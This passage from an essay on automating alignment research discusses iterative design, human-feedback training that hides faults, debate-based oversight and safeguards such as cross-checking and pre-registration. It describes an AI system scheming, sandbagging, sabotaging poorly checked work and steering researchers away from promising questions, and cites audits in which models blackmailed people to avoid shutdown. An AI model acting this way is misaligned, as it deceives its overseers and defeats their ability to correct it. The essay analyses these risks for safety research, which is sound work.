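In science, later experiments usually expose bad judgement, so researchers can correct it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. If the system is capable enough to resist correction, developers may not get a second attempt.

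*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* adds that the warning signs may disappear before deployment. It compares training on human feedback to an executive paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers will fix some faults but hide others. Similarly, training a model on human approval removes the bad behaviour that people notice but leaves some of what they overlook. This can happen even with weak models.

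A more theoretical approach would face the same difficulty. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that theorists and experimenters are both developing solutions in a world that lacks the critical feedback, and must hope that their solutions carry over. A theorist can prove that a training method is safe under certain assumptions, but we won't find out whether a superintelligent system satisfies those assumptions until it exists. The essay recommends taking much smaller steps into the dark.

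Smaller steps would help, and they are the best argument that iteration can still do some good. Developers can recover from most mistakes about today's models, and so can learn from them which kinds of evidence mislead. But these lessons come from systems people can still understand, so they are likely to be least reliable for the first system people can't understand, where a mistake would do the most harm.

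### Which risks belong to which style

Searching against a fixed measure can tempt researchers to work only on what they can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmarks, so their agents would have nothing to optimise. A laboratory that sees weekly progress on ten measured failures may move people and computing power to those problems, even if the worst danger is an eleventh failure that nobody has defined. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others announced in 2026, believes that most safety research at AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

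Such search may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities researchers have more measures of progress and get faster feedback. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each test of a fix could require many long runs.

*Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* (2026) argues that better coding and machine-learning research strongly favour capabilities, while better mathematics mainly increases understanding. If that is right, automating framework-driven theory is less worrying in this respect, although a good theory of deep learning would presumably help capabilities too. Conceptual skills may also take little effort to improve. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* claims that it is often easy to make models much better at fairly narrow philosophical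 tasks, sometimes just by changing the prompt.

Carlsmith is less worried about speeding up capabilities by accident, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers add little. He also thinks the benefits to safety can easily outweigh that small contribution. His argument is fair for one research team but less reassuring for a whole industry that automates whatever is easiest to measure.

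Framework-driven elaboration can produce polished work within a mistaken framework. If agents start from a bad definition of safety, every theorem they prove from it shares its flaw, as with the ten studies. The definition is at least written down, so critics know where to look for the flaw.

In iterative exploration, the dangerous judgements are more scattered. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that even in a coding task, a model makes dozens of small judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. The commenter adds that people can't check these calls separately because they run through the whole process. An exploring agent makes more of them, and each can influence what it asks next. Reviewers may see a reasonable answer without knowing that the agent dropped a better question early on.

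Scheming would make both conceptual styles more dangerous, because an AI system can most easily sabotage work that people check poorly. Carlsmith also worries about sandbagging, where the system deliberately withholds good research it could do. He is more optimistic about getting safe work from a scheming system if experiments or formal methods can test the results. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof from such a system but accept a valid proof built on a definition chosen to mislead. In an exploration, the system could steer people away from a promising question. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and found it plausible that the first automated alignment researchers wouldn't be either.

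### The optimists' replies

Leike's main reply is that developers need only an automated researcher about as good as they are, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They can understand the automated researcher's work because alignment is their own field. This answers the concern about arguments that people can't follow, at least for the first such researcher, but not the concern about shared blind spots, since experts can understand every sentence of a paper and still accept its mistaken assumption.

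He also cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which its models became much better aligned over six months of 2025. One group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to essentially zero after fairly simple changes to the training data. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have become more aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. The audits are proxies too, and Leike calls them very imperfect.

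If models have poor research taste, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Replication works well against chance errors but much less well against a shared flaw, as the hundred studies above show, unless the people or models who repeat the work start from different assumptions. Leike adds that his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions about taste, so automating everything else would still help enormously. But these decisions can matter far more than the time spent on them suggests, because one bad judgement made in an hour can make a year of experiments meaningless.

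Another reason for optimism is that more effort could reduce the danger a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. On this view, the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe are more a reason for further work than for giving up.

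### Safeguards

Resolution is building its research programme around both theory and experiment. Its founders expect theory to allow more automation because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They want to use proofs and experiments as separate filters. If each filter lets through 10% of false results and the two are independent, 1% get past both. A badly chosen definition could still get through, because both the proofs and the experiments would use it. The founders acknowledge that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

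They plan to reduce correlated mistakes by having models from different companies check each other's work and by pursuing several research approaches that could fail independently. The cross-checking should help with errors that come from one model's training. But models trained on the same alignment literature may still share its assumptions, so using different approaches is probably the more valuable protection.

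Scalable oversight is the usual proposal for judgements that people can't make well on their own. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person needs to judge only the point that decides the dispute. Irving described an obstacle that appeared when human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the other would reply that an honest opponent should be able to point to it. Irving said nobody has a good solution to this yet.

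Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, which are easy to recombine. A safety assessment consists of many uncertain estimates that depend on each other, and no existing method recombines them satisfactorily. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers could borrow from this practice.

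They also propose several tests:

- One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review.
- People who are not experts in a field judge work with AI assistance, and experts then grade their verdicts. The experts supply the known answers that are missing in open research.
- Agents continue real projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, starting from the original notes and code, so that researchers can compare the outcome with what people found.
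- An agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent then tries to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and its success measures how much they preserve.

The last proposal would reduce how much people have to read and combine. But if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, a faithful condensation will contain it too. The proposal should therefore suit exploratory work better, where the main difficulty is the length of the record.

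For framework-driven work, reviewers would probably do better to list the assumptions that many results share and challenge those first. In the example of the ten studies, halving the chance of the shared flaw would halve the remaining risk, whereas checking the individual studies more carefully would barely reduce it. For exploratory work, developers can make it harder for agents to revise the record of their work. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any results, and the software then stopped them from changing it.

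These safeguards take time, so Carlsmith still wants developers to be able to slow capabilities research even if automated alignment research succeeds. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving when the right time to slow down would be, he said "Now". He thought one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably achieve it.
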